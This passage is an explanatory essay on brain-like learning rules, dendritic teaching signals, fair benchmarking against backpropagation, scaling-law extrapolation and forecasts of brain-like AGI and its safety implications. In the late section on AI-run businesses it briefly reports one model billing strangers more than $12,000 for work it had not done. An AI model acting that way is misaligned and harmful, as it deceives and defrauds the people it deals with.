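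The experiment used slices from the hippocampus, although O'Reilly presents it as direct evidence for a theory of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. Jang and colleagues argue that the same rule operates in both places, but this has yet to be tested in the neocortex. O'Reilly also proposes that calcium drives two competing enzymes, a fast one that strengthens the synapse and a slow one that weakens it, so rising activity favours strengthening. The experiment did not measure either enzyme.

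Several theories predict this result. Equilibrium propagation also changes weights according to the difference between two states of activity. But the predictive term in latent predictive learning weakens active synapses when the receiving neuron's activity rises. The experiment is therefore evidence against that term at these synapses, unless the rule's Hebbian term outweighs it.

The experimenters also set both activity levels themselves, so the result cannot show whether a brain's own activity would carry the right error to each neuron.

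### Error signals in dendrites

Whether neurons receive individual error signals is hard to test, because researchers rarely know which neurons should become more active for an animal to do better. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding themselves how each neuron would affect the task. In each of six mice, they chose two groups of four or five neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. The difference between the two groups' activity rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. More activity in the first group, called P+, turned the pattern towards the target, and more activity in the second, P−, turned it away.

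The team compared activity near each cell body with activity in the neuron's outer dendrites, where feedback from other brain areas is thought to arrive. They used the size of a signal near the cell body to predict the size of the matching dendritic signal, then measured how much larger or smaller the actual dendritic signal was than predicted.

When the error was shrinking, dendritic signals were larger than expected in P+ neurons and smaller than expected in P− neurons, and the pattern reversed when the error was growing. All six mice showed this. A single signal broadcast to the whole brain would instead have affected both groups in the same way. When the team used light to activate inhibitory neurons that suppress the outer dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and learning was disrupted.

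In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, which accompanied the study's publication in *Nature* in February 2026, team leader Mark Harnett calls the study the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The finding makes it hard to see weight perturbation as a full account of this kind of learning, because that rule gives every synapse the same score.

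This finding is consistent with feedback alignment and target propagation as well as backpropagation, because all three give each neuron its own signal. They differ in how they calculate it. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues do not know where the signals come from, and accept that they may help to control activity from moment to moment instead of changing synapses. Suppressing the dendrites also made the neurons less active overall, so the mice may have failed partly because they had less control over the neurons.

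Outer dendrites carry other information too. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* reports recordings from neurons of the same broad type in mice that licked left or right after a sound. According to a reviewer's summary in eLife, dendritic activity was closely tied to the sound, while activity in the cell bodies more often accompanied the tongue's movement or its contact with the water port.

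Brain-computer interfaces could test competing learning rules more directly, because the experimenter knows how each chosen neuron affects the outcome. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) proposes subtracting the average activity in early trials from that in late trials and comparing the difference with the change each rule predicts. In a simulated network, this comparison correctly identified whether the network had learned from detailed errors or only from rewards. It worked only when the feedback used to assign errors differed enough from the neurons' true effects, because otherwise both kinds of learning predict almost the same change in activity.

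## How to run a fairer comparison and weigh its result

Brain recordings can help tell learning rules apart, but accuracy tests are still needed to show whether a rule can learn anything difficult. People who run these tests, or read papers about them, can avoid the most common errors by following six steps: stating the claim, equalising the networks and tuning, adding two controls, using two objectives, adding a single-pass stream, and measuring at several sizes.

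### State the claim under test

A researcher who reports that a rule does not scale could be testing any of three claims:

1. The brain uses this rule.
2. The rule is powerful enough to learn what brains learn.
3. The rule is useful engineering, because it trains networks better or more cheaply than backpropagation.

A rule can pass on one claim and fail on another. Backpropagation is excellent engineering, but it requires copying weights in a way that a brain could not. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a version of predictive coding matched backpropagation on small photographs but needed about 100 times as much computation. That makes it poor engineering on present-day chips but hardly counts against the claim that a brain could use it. They also point out that these chips suit backpropagation's large batches of dense arithmetic and run scattered local updates inefficiently, so the engineering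 verdict depends partly on the hardware.

*Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) stated in advance that it would test whether direct feedback alignment, which sends errors straight from the output to every layer, could train language models to a better result than backpropagation with the same amount of computation. It could not, but the paper added that the rule might still be of interest as a model of the brain. Treating the result as a verdict on the brain would confuse a claim about computational efficiency with a claim about how the brain learns.

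### Equal networks and equal tuning

The experimenter should next give both rules the same architecture and the same tuning budget. Otherwise, a difference in architecture or tuning can be mistaken for a difference between the rules.

Research on optimisers shows how much a poorly tuned baseline can distort a comparison. AdamW, a variant of Adam, has long been the standard optimiser for language models, and developers of rival optimisers have claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. For *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers with equal care and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A baseline that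 scores well below published results for the same network may also be poorly tuned.

Using identical settings for both methods is also unfair, because each may work best with different ones. Wen and colleagues found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, worked best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and about 0.1 for AdamW. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore separates three things a study can measure: the best result each method reaches with a comparable search, the result with settings carried over from elsewhere by a published formula, and how wide a range of settings works well. The first suits a claim about how well a rule can perform. The third matters more for a claim about the brain, since an animal cannot repeat its development to try different learning rates, although evolution may have done some of the tuning.

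A reader can check whether the methods received equal effort if the paper gives enough detail. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends reporting the values tried, the number of trials for each method, how the researchers chose the final settings, and whether every baseline had the same budget. Choosing settings by their score on the test images is a more familiar fault, but it may do less harm to a comparison. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports, from 36,000 trained model variants, that rankings barely changed when all the models were tuned this way. The fault would be serious if only one side were tuned this way.

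Even when both rules use the same architecture, it may suit one better than the other. Launay, Poli and Krzakala (2019), in *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment*, trained a network with three layers of 800 units on CIFAR-10. Direct feedback alignment scored 40.24% with ReLU, a standard activation function that turns negative sums into zero. It scored 52.94% with a lower learning rate and an unusual function that multiplies negative sums by −0.5. An experimenter who tried only the standard function would have underestimated the rule by almost 13 points. A fairer comparison would run both rules in two networks, one that suits backpropagation and one that suits the candidate. If the gap between the rules changes greatly from one network to the other, much of it comes from the architecture.

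### Two controls

Every comparison needs a matched run with backpropagation, to show what the network can achieve. It also needs a frozen-layer control, in which the hidden layers keep their starting weights and only the final classifier learns. Without this control, an experimenter can credit a rule with accuracy that the network would have reached without training its hidden layers.

Illing, Gerstner and Brea (2019), in *Biologically plausible deep learning*, measured how far a network can get without training its hidden layer. Their networks had one hidden layer of 5,000 units, each connected to a small patch of the image. Some of the frozen networks used random weights, and others used Gabor filters, which are striped patterns similar to those that neurons in V1 respond to. In other networks, the hidden layer learned without labels, by methods that local rules can carry out. The accuracies,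 in per cent:

| Hidden layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None, classifier applied to the pixels | 91.9 | 41.1 |
| Frozen, random weights | 98.4 | 52.0 |
| Frozen, Gabor filters | 98.9 | 55.6 |
| Trained by sparse coding | 98.4 | 50.2 |
| Trained by independent component analysis | 98.8 | 53.9 |
| Trained by backpropagation | 98.8 | 58.3 |

On MNIST the frozen Gabor filters did as well as backpropagation, so coming close to backpropagation in such a network is almost no evidence that a new rule learns well. On CIFAR-10 both unsupervised methods in the table did worse than the frozen filters. Gabor filters start with an advantage, since their design draws on knowledge of the visual system. They are a simple form of inherited structure, and a rule that starts from random weights has to make up for the lack of it.

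A more informative figure than the accuracy gap is the share of the available improvement that a rule achieves:

share = (rule − frozen) / (backpropagation − frozen)

Suppose a new rule, starting from the Gabor filters, scored 56.5% on CIFAR-10 in this network. It would trail backpropagation by only 1.8 points, but its share would be 0.9/2.7, or one third, so it would have missed most of what training the hidden layer can add. On MNIST the share has no useful meaning, because backpropagation did not beat the frozen filters. In that case, the experimenter needs a harder task or a deeper network.

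Launay and colleagues found a good score that owed little to learning in the early layers. Direct feedback alignment reached 62.65% on CIFAR-10 in a network with three convolutional layers, well above its best score in the fully connected network. The cosine of the angle between its learning signals and those of backpropagation was 0.59 in the third convolutional layer, 0.15 in the second and 0.02 in the first, where the updates were essentially random. Random filters still pick up useful features, and much of the remaining learning happened in the classifier. In a 16-layer network trained on enlarged CIFAR-100 images, where random features are not enough, the same rule scored 1%, the same as guessing, while backpropagation scored 60%.

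### Two objectives and a stream

The fourth step is to repeat the comparison with a labelled and an unlabelled objective, to separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the objective. If the gap between the rules is large with labels and nearly disappears without them, the labels probably caused it. If the gap stays the same, poor credit assignment is the more likely cause. This step also needs the frozen-layer control, because if both rules score only slightly above the frozen network, a small gap is weak evidence that they learn equally well.

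Even tests without labels usually show the network shuffled images many times. One reviewer of the 2018 ImageNet test by Bartunov and colleagues asked whether presenting static images repeatedly, in batches and with labels, was a behaviourally realistic task, and suggested looking for difficult tasks that people solve. A single-pass stream is closer to such tasks. The network receives each experience once, in its natural order, and the experimenter tests it on both recent and older material.

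Adding the stream helps expose rules that learn slowly or forget quickly. Such a rule can match backpropagation after 500 shuffled epochs but fall far behind after one ordered pass. Stopping training too early can also make a slow rule look less capable than it is. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) reports that its local rule needed more epochs as networks became deeper. With a fixed number of epochs, such a rule would appear to get worse with depth partly because the deeper networks had not finished learning. A test error that is still falling when training stops is a sign of this problem.

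Plotting the error throughout training reveals both problems, but a comparison halfway through a run can give the wrong winner. Wen and colleagues found that two optimisers' curves could cross several times as the learning rate came down towards the end. The experimenter should fix the end point in advance and also report the best point, since the two can give different results, as they did for the widest networks in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*.

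### Several sizes

The last step is to measure the gap at several widths, depths, amounts of data and levels of task difficulty, because the order of two rules can change with any of them. In the convolutional network that Lv and colleagues used, predictive coding beat feedback alignment by about 2 points on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but lost to it by 3.5 points on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and by 17 points on those of CIFAR-100.

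The same thing happens with other design choices. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest optimisers' speed advantage over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times in models with 100 million weights to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. The ranking also changed with the amount of training text per weight. Muon did best with relatively little text, but two other optimisers overtook it at eight times the standard amount.

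The experimenter should vary model size and the amount of training data independently. *Survey of Optimizers* recommends a grid with at least two model sizes, one at least four times as large as the other, and both a small and a large training set for each. For brain-like rules, the experimenter should also vary width and depth separately. Widening a network can help a local rule while deepening it does harm, so a test that increases both together could hide the two effects.

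### How two rules can swap places

Test error often falls along a simple curve as a network grows:

error = c + a·N^(−b)

Here N is the number of weights, c is the error that would remain in an infinitely large network, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how quickly the error falls. As an invented example, suppose the percentage error is 5 + 400·N^(−0.2) with backpropagation and 5 + 1,000·N^(−0.25) with a local rule.

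| Number of weights | Backpropagation error (%) | Local rule error (%) | Local rule's disadvantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 45.0 | 61.2 | 16.2 |
| 1 million | 30.2 | 36.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 million | 20.9 | 22.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 million | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 billion | 11.3 | 10.6 | −0.7 |
| 10 billion | 9.0 | 8.2 | −0.8 |

The curves cross where the two errors are equal. Both have the same c, so it cancels:

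400·N^(−0.2) = 1,000·N^(−0.25)

N^0.05 = 2.5

N = 2.5^20 ≈ 91 million

Backpropagation is better until the network reaches 91 million weights, after which the local rule is better. If the labels on the two curves were swapped, a local rule that looked excellent in small networks would do worse than backpropagation in large ones.

A test at one size gives only one point on each rule's error curve, and many different curves pass through that point. At a million weights, the local rule has an error of about 36.6%. A rule with the curve 5 + 126·N^(−0.1) would have almost exactly the same error, so a test at that size could not distinguish the two. At a billion weights, however, the local rule's error would be 10.6% and the other rule's 20.9%, compared with 11.3% for backpropagation.

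Three sizes are not enough either, because the formula has three unknown quantities and can usually fit three points perfectly. At least four are needed to test whether the formula fits. Even with more sizes, small errors in the fit can move the crossing a long way. If the local rule's b were 0.24 instead of 0.25, the curves would cross at about 9 billion weights, a hundred times further out. If its c were 7 instead of 5, they would never cross, and the gap would shrink to about 1.2 points near 8 billion weights before widening towards 2.

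Real curves can also change slope. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) notes that b can take different values in different ranges, and *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes "broken" scaling laws made of several pieces. A curve fitted to networks with up to ten million weights is therefore weak evidence about a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, ten million times as many.

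In practice, which of two methods performs better can change with scale. In fully connected networks on MNIST, Illing, Gerstner and Brea found that sparse coding beat frozen random weights when the hidden layer was small, and lost to them when it was large. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) uses a scaling formula to calculate how much compute is needed before a more compute-intensive way of training language models should become the better choice.

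Filipovich and colleagues fitted such curves to direct feedback alignment, a brain-inspired rule. They listed four possible results beforehand: it could be better than backpropagation at every scale, better only at large scale, worse only at large scale, or worse at every scale. They trained transformers with 57 million to 509 million weights to predict the next piece of text, passing through the data once and tuning each rule separately. As a control, they trained only the topmost layer.

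The fitted error fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.071 with backpropagation, −0.040 with direct feedback alignment and −0.019 in the control. Ten times as much computation therefore cut the error by about 15%, 9% and 4%. Direct feedback alignment beat the control, so it did train the deeper layers, but it fell further behind backpropagation as computation increased. It did worse than backpropagation throughout, even when Filipovich and colleagues assumed that it needed only a third of the computation for the same model and data. The models covered only about one order of magnitude in size, and a different version of the rule might do better. Still, comparing the three slopes gives far more information about scaling than a single accuracy gap could.

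### How much a failure should change one's mind

Suppose a learning rule performs worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. The more surprising that gap would be if the brain used the rule, the more it should lower our belief that the brain does use it. We can calculate by how much with Bayes' rule. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Before the test, a reader gives the rule a 10% chance of being one that the brain uses. If the brain does use it, the reader expects a gap with probability 0.6, because the conditions of the test could make even the right rule look poor. If the brain does not use it, the reader expects a gap with probability 0.95, because most rules fall behind backpropagation on ImageNet. After seeing a gap, the reader's belief should be

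(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.915 ≈ 6.6%

The failure lowers belief by about a third. It counts against the rule, but not heavily, because the reader half expected it either way.

Now suppose that the experimenter follows all six steps and finds a gap in every test. Few excuses remain, so the reader gives this result a probability of only 0.1 if the brain uses the rule, and 0.9 if it does not:

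(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2%

This calculation starts again from 10% because the full set of tests includes the labelled test. Starting from 6.6% would count the failure on that test twice and give 0.8%.

Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of brain-like rules is about the first of these probabilities. A defender who thinks the brain's own rule would show a gap on ImageNet 90% of the time should move only from 10% to 9.5%. A critic who puts the figure at 20% should drop from the same 10% to 2.3%. Each should write down their figure before seeing the result, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a failure was expected.

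A success can change belief more than a failure. With the first reader's numbers, the chance of no gap is 0.4 if the brain uses the rule and 0.05 if it does not, so near-parity on ImageNet would raise belief that the brain uses the rule from 10% to 47%. But 0.05 is far too low for a rule that researchers designed to imitate backpropagation, such as one whose feedback weights learn to match the forward ones, because that rule should do well whether or not any brain uses it. If the two chances were 0.7 and 0.6, success would raise belief only to 11.5%.

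The same failure has a different weight for each of the three claims:

| Claim under test | What failure on ImageNet says | What would say more |
|---|---|---|
| The brain uses this rule | Weak evidence against it, since the brain's own rule might also fail under these conditions | A gap in all the fairer tests, or recordings that show how synapses and individual neurons change during learning |
| The rule is powerful enough to learn what brains learn | Moderate evidence against the version tested, provided that backpropagation does well in the same network | Error curves over many sizes, with and without labels, and a mathematical reason for the failure |
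| The rule is useful engineering | Strong evidence against using it for similar tasks on present-day chips | Error at equal cost on the intended task and hardware |

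## What scaling results say about brain-like AGI

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, an AI that could learn to do nearly anything people can, built on the same main learning principles as the human brain. Most brain-like learning rules trail backpropagation on hard tasks. Whether this means brain-like AGI could not compete with other AI depends on what "compete" means and on several assumptions that the benchmarks do not test.

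### What it would mean to compete

A design is competitive if it reaches the same capability as its rivals with comparable compute (the total computation that training takes), data and development time. An accuracy gap doesn't directly measure any of these.

A design that needs more computation per example can still need less in total if it learns from fewer examples. Suppose a brain-like design needs 100 times as much computation per example as a language model but reaches the same capability from a thousandth as many examples. Its training then takes a tenth of the computation. Someone who knew only the hundredfold figure would wrongly reject the design. Al Mubasher and Awad report a figure of about that size for one version of predictive coding.

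Error curves measured at several model sizes can be used to estimate how much compute a learning rule needs to reach a given error. The exponents that Filipovich and colleagues fitted imply that halving a language model's error would take about 17,000 times as much compute with backpropagation (2^(1/0.071)) and about 34 million times as much with direct feedback alignment (2^(1/0.040)). Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models in the experiment, but if the trends held, direct feedback alignment would need far too much compute to compete with backpropagation.

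### From a benchmark gap to brain-like AGI

The brain itself is a reason to doubt the argument against brain-like AGI, which assumes that such an AGI would have to use one of the rules researchers have already tested. People learn to program, run companies and do mathematics, so at least one system built on the brain's principles reaches general intelligence. If every published rule falls short of that, the brain probably uses something else, or combines one of these rules with mechanisms that the tests leave out.

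However, the brain's existence doesn't show that such a system would run efficiently on a chip. The brain's synapses all work at once and store their strengths where they use them, while a chip has to move numbers between memory and processor. The brain's existence also doesn't show that anyone will work out its methods soon.

An engineer could copy the brain's objectives, wiring and way of gathering experience, but train the result with backpropagation instead of a local learning rule. Learning in biological tissue has to be local because a synapse has no access to the strength of other synapses. A computer can read any weight in its memory, so it doesn't have this weight transport problem.

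Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His alternative, JEPA, learns to predict a compressed description of its input instead of every pixel or word. The news site Transformer calls such designs loosely brain-inspired in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). JEPA models learn by backpropagation, so Forward-Forward's failure on ImageNet is not evidence about how well they will perform.

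If brains forget less because neural activity settles before the synapses change, as Song and colleagues argue, a design that used backpropagation instead might lose that benefit. Replacing the brain's learning rule is safe only if the brain's advantage comes from something else.

If O'Reilly's theory is right, the cortex already approximates backpropagation, so any advantage that people have over current AI would come from objectives, architecture or data, including the second, faster kind of learning that O'Reilly describes. The poor scores of other local rules would not matter for brain-like AGI, since the brain would not be using those rules. But the theory also removes one reason to expect a leap in AI capability, because AI developers would already have the brain's main learning rule.

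The benchmarks do count against the plan of scaling up an existing strictly local learning rule on present-day chips, but few people who expect brain-like AGI have that plan in mind.

### Byrnes's forecast

Steven Byrnes, who argues that the cortex largely learns from scratch, made an unusually specific forecast in 2025. Byrnes thinks that language models will never become AGI and that a different kind of AI, using something like the cortex's algorithm, eventually will. The forecast has three parts:

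- Training would need about 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022, perhaps little enough for one consumer gaming GPU.
- Getting from a system that is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence, which works things out far better and faster than people in almost every field, would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. It would take two years at most.
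- The new kind of AI would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though Byrnes does not rule out a shorter or longer wait.

OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would finish that many in 23 days if they ran at full speed. A gaming GPU doing 10¹⁴ per second would take more than six years. Byrnes guesses that one such GPU would need only "many months", which implies roughly ten times fewer operations still.

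Byrnes expects so little research at the end because a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early. A brain-like system would start with nothing to imitate, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes therefore expects most of the work to come before the system does anything impressive. Once it can reach human-level understanding on its own, more training and a few improvements should take it further.

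A simulation based on a correct and complete theory of the cortex could see, talk, reason and invent, if it also included the brain structures that work with the cortex. No existing theory has produced one. Byrnes points out that dozens of theories disagree about what the cortex's six or so layers do, and that the simulations supporting them are toy models with no practical use. Byrnes concludes that the existing theories are incomplete.

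Like critics of local rules, Byrnes counts failure to scale against a theory of the brain. But he draws the opposite conclusion about AGI, because he thinks the theory is wrong and the brain's real algorithm has not been found yet.

A simulation may still fail because of its architecture or training. But if Byrnes's own forecast is right and the real algorithm needs only about 10²² operations, university researchers can afford to test a correct theory properly, so a lack of compute could explain few of the failures.

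### What the history of language models suggests

In 2026 Byrnes added an argument, based on the record of language models, about whether a new machine learning approach gets close to its best efficiency soon after people start using it or improves through thousands of small inventions over many years. If it gets close soon, little would separate a working brain-like system from a very powerful one.

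Byrnes (2026) estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since developers adopted the transformer in 2018. He attributes about a threefold gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, at most 1.5-fold to five smaller changes, and perhaps twofold to everything else. Multiplied together, these gains come to ninefold.

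Much larger estimates exist, including one that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that innovations they did not test add less than another tenfold. According to MIT FutureTech's summary of this work, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gain came from innovations that help more as training compute grows.

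Byrnes gives an example of how such an innovation can look like steady progress. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the network it replaced when both were run at 2018 scale, and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Someone measuring progress over those seven years would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

A brain-like design whose advantage grows with compute could look ordinary in a small network and do very well in a large one, so its supporters might reasonably ask for a bigger test. That defence doesn't help Byrnes much, because a system that reaches AGI on a handful of chips must already have a large advantage at small scale, where researchers have tested brain-like models for decades.

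Byrnes calls the language-model record fairly weak evidence for a sudden leap, which seems right because it covers only one family of systems. The cost of matching GPT-2, an early language model, fell about 600-fold in seven years, from $43,000 to $73. Byrnes roughly attributes 6-fold of this to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to fitting the software to the hardware and 8-fold to better data. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to depend much less on its data, so the gain from better data would hardly apply. But that expectation is part of the forecast, and the language-model record cannot confirm it.

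### Objections to the forecast

No one has demonstrated a brain-like system with anything like these abilities. Byrnes accepts this, and also accepts that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but offers exceptions that include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Large companies were not spending billions of dollars to develop either of these, as they are with AI.

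A related objection is that an incomplete version of a powerful method is usually useful. Developers would use it alongside language models and improve it in public, so its abilities would grow over years. Byrnes replies that a system learning without imitation must compete with language models before anyone takes much notice, and by then it is nearly complete. This reply depends on the weak versions being useless. Robotics is a plausible counterexample, since it offers language models little text to imitate and a partly brain-like learner could earn money there early. Byrnes allows that early versions might do so.

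The forecast that one gaming GPU would be enough for AGI also has a memory problem. At one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, a simulation would need 100 terabytes, roughly 3,000 times the memory of a gaming GPU, which has about 32 gigabytes. The forecast can be right only if the algorithm needs to store far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses. That is possible, because biological synapses are noisy and a brain may store the same information many times, but nobody knows how much of the brain an AGI could leave out.

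Other critics argue that the choice of algorithm matters less than the amount of compute and data, because networks such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM handle long text quite differently from transformers yet perform about as well. But all these networks learn by backpropagation, usually by predicting the next piece of text. Their similar scores show that the architecture is easy to replace, and do not test the effect of changing the objective or the way the system gathers experience.

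The most practical objection to Byrnes's view is that current AI keeps improving. If language models reach the same abilities first, the brain's algorithm may matter less than Byrnes thinks, even if Byrnes is right about how it works. One way to check is to see whether newer models can do the things Byrnes listed as beyond AI in 2025.

### Byrnes's examples in late 2026

The main example was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. Current AI is still far from that. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), three leading models each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had $1,000, a bank account and a website, and that all 15 lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. One business, Santa Picked Up, made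 four sales and lost $177.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier test that went worse, in which seven models each received $300, a computer, and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours the models had earned nothing, and one had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

These tests lasted about three days, and most human founders would also lose money in that time. A longer trial had mixed results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that monthly revenue rose 127.7% at one of the three companies the AI runs, while revenue at another was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it. Those companies already had customers, so running them is easier than founding one. The example still stands, but hardly any person could meet that standard either. Language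 models' failure to meet it is also no evidence that a brain-like system would succeed.

In 2025 Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, to show that a solution can exist long before anyone finds it. That example is now out of date, because in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs.

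Byrnes used the hypothesis as an analogy to suggest that a hard problem, perhaps including intelligence, may have a simple answer. Byrnes had not predicted that AI would fail to prove the hypothesis. The first proof was enormous, though someone may yet find a short one. The result counts more against Byrnes's view that language models would only ever be research tools, like search engines, because an AI that helps settle such a problem could plausibly help find a better learning algorithm too.

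In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes revised part of the case, saying that "plateau" had been the wrong word for language models' future because they could keep improving in some ways but never gain certain other abilities. Byrnes also conceded that an earlier prediction would probably not have included the abilities they now have.

Byrnes still thinks language models lack open-ended continual learning. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes training a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of tables of numbers called matrices) removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject as input and asking it questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail because its weights stay fixed while it reads. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must already understand matrix multiplication. A person builds up these ideas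 over weeks as the brain's synapses change, while the model has to start again from the raw text for each new word it writes, with a limited number of layers to make sense of it.

Critics reply that the model can write notes to itself. It could work out one idea, write it down in a form it can easily use, and build on that in the next step. Byrnes answers that the notes are just more textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch. One critic also mentions a method Sakana AI published in February 2026 that turns a document directly into changes to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as the kind of continual learning that matters.

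Nobody had run the linear-algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The Riemann proof required a lot of reasoning built on earlier reasoning, but it is not a substitute for that experiment, because Claude had already learned modern mathematics in training and the proof-checking software could catch its mistakes. Byrnes's claim is about inventing whole new sets of concepts without such help. The claim has become narrower than a reader of the 2025 forecast might expect, and it is easier to test.

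### How long a new paradigm might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily decades away, even if it needs a new approach. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule an equally important advance has even odds of arriving within the next nine years. An advance as important as modern deep learning, which dates from about 2010, has even odds of arriving within 16 years.

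In the simplest version of the law, if T years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of another within t years is

t / (T + t)

Setting this equal to a quarter gives t = T/3, or about three years for an advance like the transformer and five for one like deep learning. These match Alexander's figures. Alexander does not consider a replacement for backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, but the same formula applies:

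| Advance as important as | Years since then | 25% chance within | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 36% | 74% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 24% | 61% |
| Backpropagation | 40 | 13 years | 11% | 38% |

The answer depends heavily on what the new approach has to replace. Alexander, like LeCun, expects AGI to use deep learning in some form. A brain-like design that keeps backpropagation belongs in one of the first two rows, and one that needs an entirely new learning rule belongs in the last.

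The formula uses only elapsed time, and its result changes with the starting point chosen. It gives the chance of an advance of a certain size, which need not be brain-like or lead to AGI. Alexander thinks it probably overstates the wait, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI is beginning to do some of the research. The formula is good enough for Alexander's purpose, which is to show that the wait could be short even if "we need a new paradigm."

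Alexander also expects less delay between invention and use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have very large data centres, so they could train a promising new design at full size almost immediately. This argument applies most directly to designs that run well on existing chips, since a learning rule that relies on slow settling or scattered local updates might have to wait for new hardware.

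Alexander and Byrnes disagree about who would make the switch. Alexander thinks the large companies will keep scaling language models while that works, then try the alternatives they already know about and continue from there, so progress would look fairly smooth from outside. Byrnes expects a small group to make the switch with few chips and little warning.

### Consequences for safety planning

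If brain-like designs cannot compete, safety researchers can concentrate on language models and their successors. But benchmark gaps between learning rules are not enough on their own to justify that focus, because they provide little evidence about brain-like designs that use backpropagation or about learning rules nobody has found yet.

If brain-like ideas enter AI gradually through the large companies, many current plans still work. For example, governments could still monitor the biggest data centres. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale-dependent improvements as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail without limits on compute, which makes compute the better thing to control. However, a single round of tests before release would not be enough, because a system that keeps learning after release can acquire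 abilities it lacked when its developers tested it.

Byrnes's forecast, if correct, would undermine much more of the current approach. If AGI needs only a few chips, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one, and monitoring data centres would help only slightly. If AGI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, researchers would have little time to study weaker versions. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how to align and safely contain such systems before the systems look important. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) prioritises designing reward functions, which determine the outcomes a system learns to seek. Byrnes hopes to learn from how human social instincts make people care about one another.

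An AI that learns from reward needs a safe reward function whether it adjusts its weights by backpropagation or by a local rule, so work on one is useful even to someone who doubts the forecast of one gaming GPU. The reason to start early is that the work may take many years, and the table above gives appreciable odds of a major advance within five years.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models could help people developing the alternatives, by making a new paradigm sound like the safe choice. The evidence on learning rules doesn't support that impression. A system can learn like a brain without having human motives, because its motives depend on what it finds rewarding.

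### Results that would change the odds

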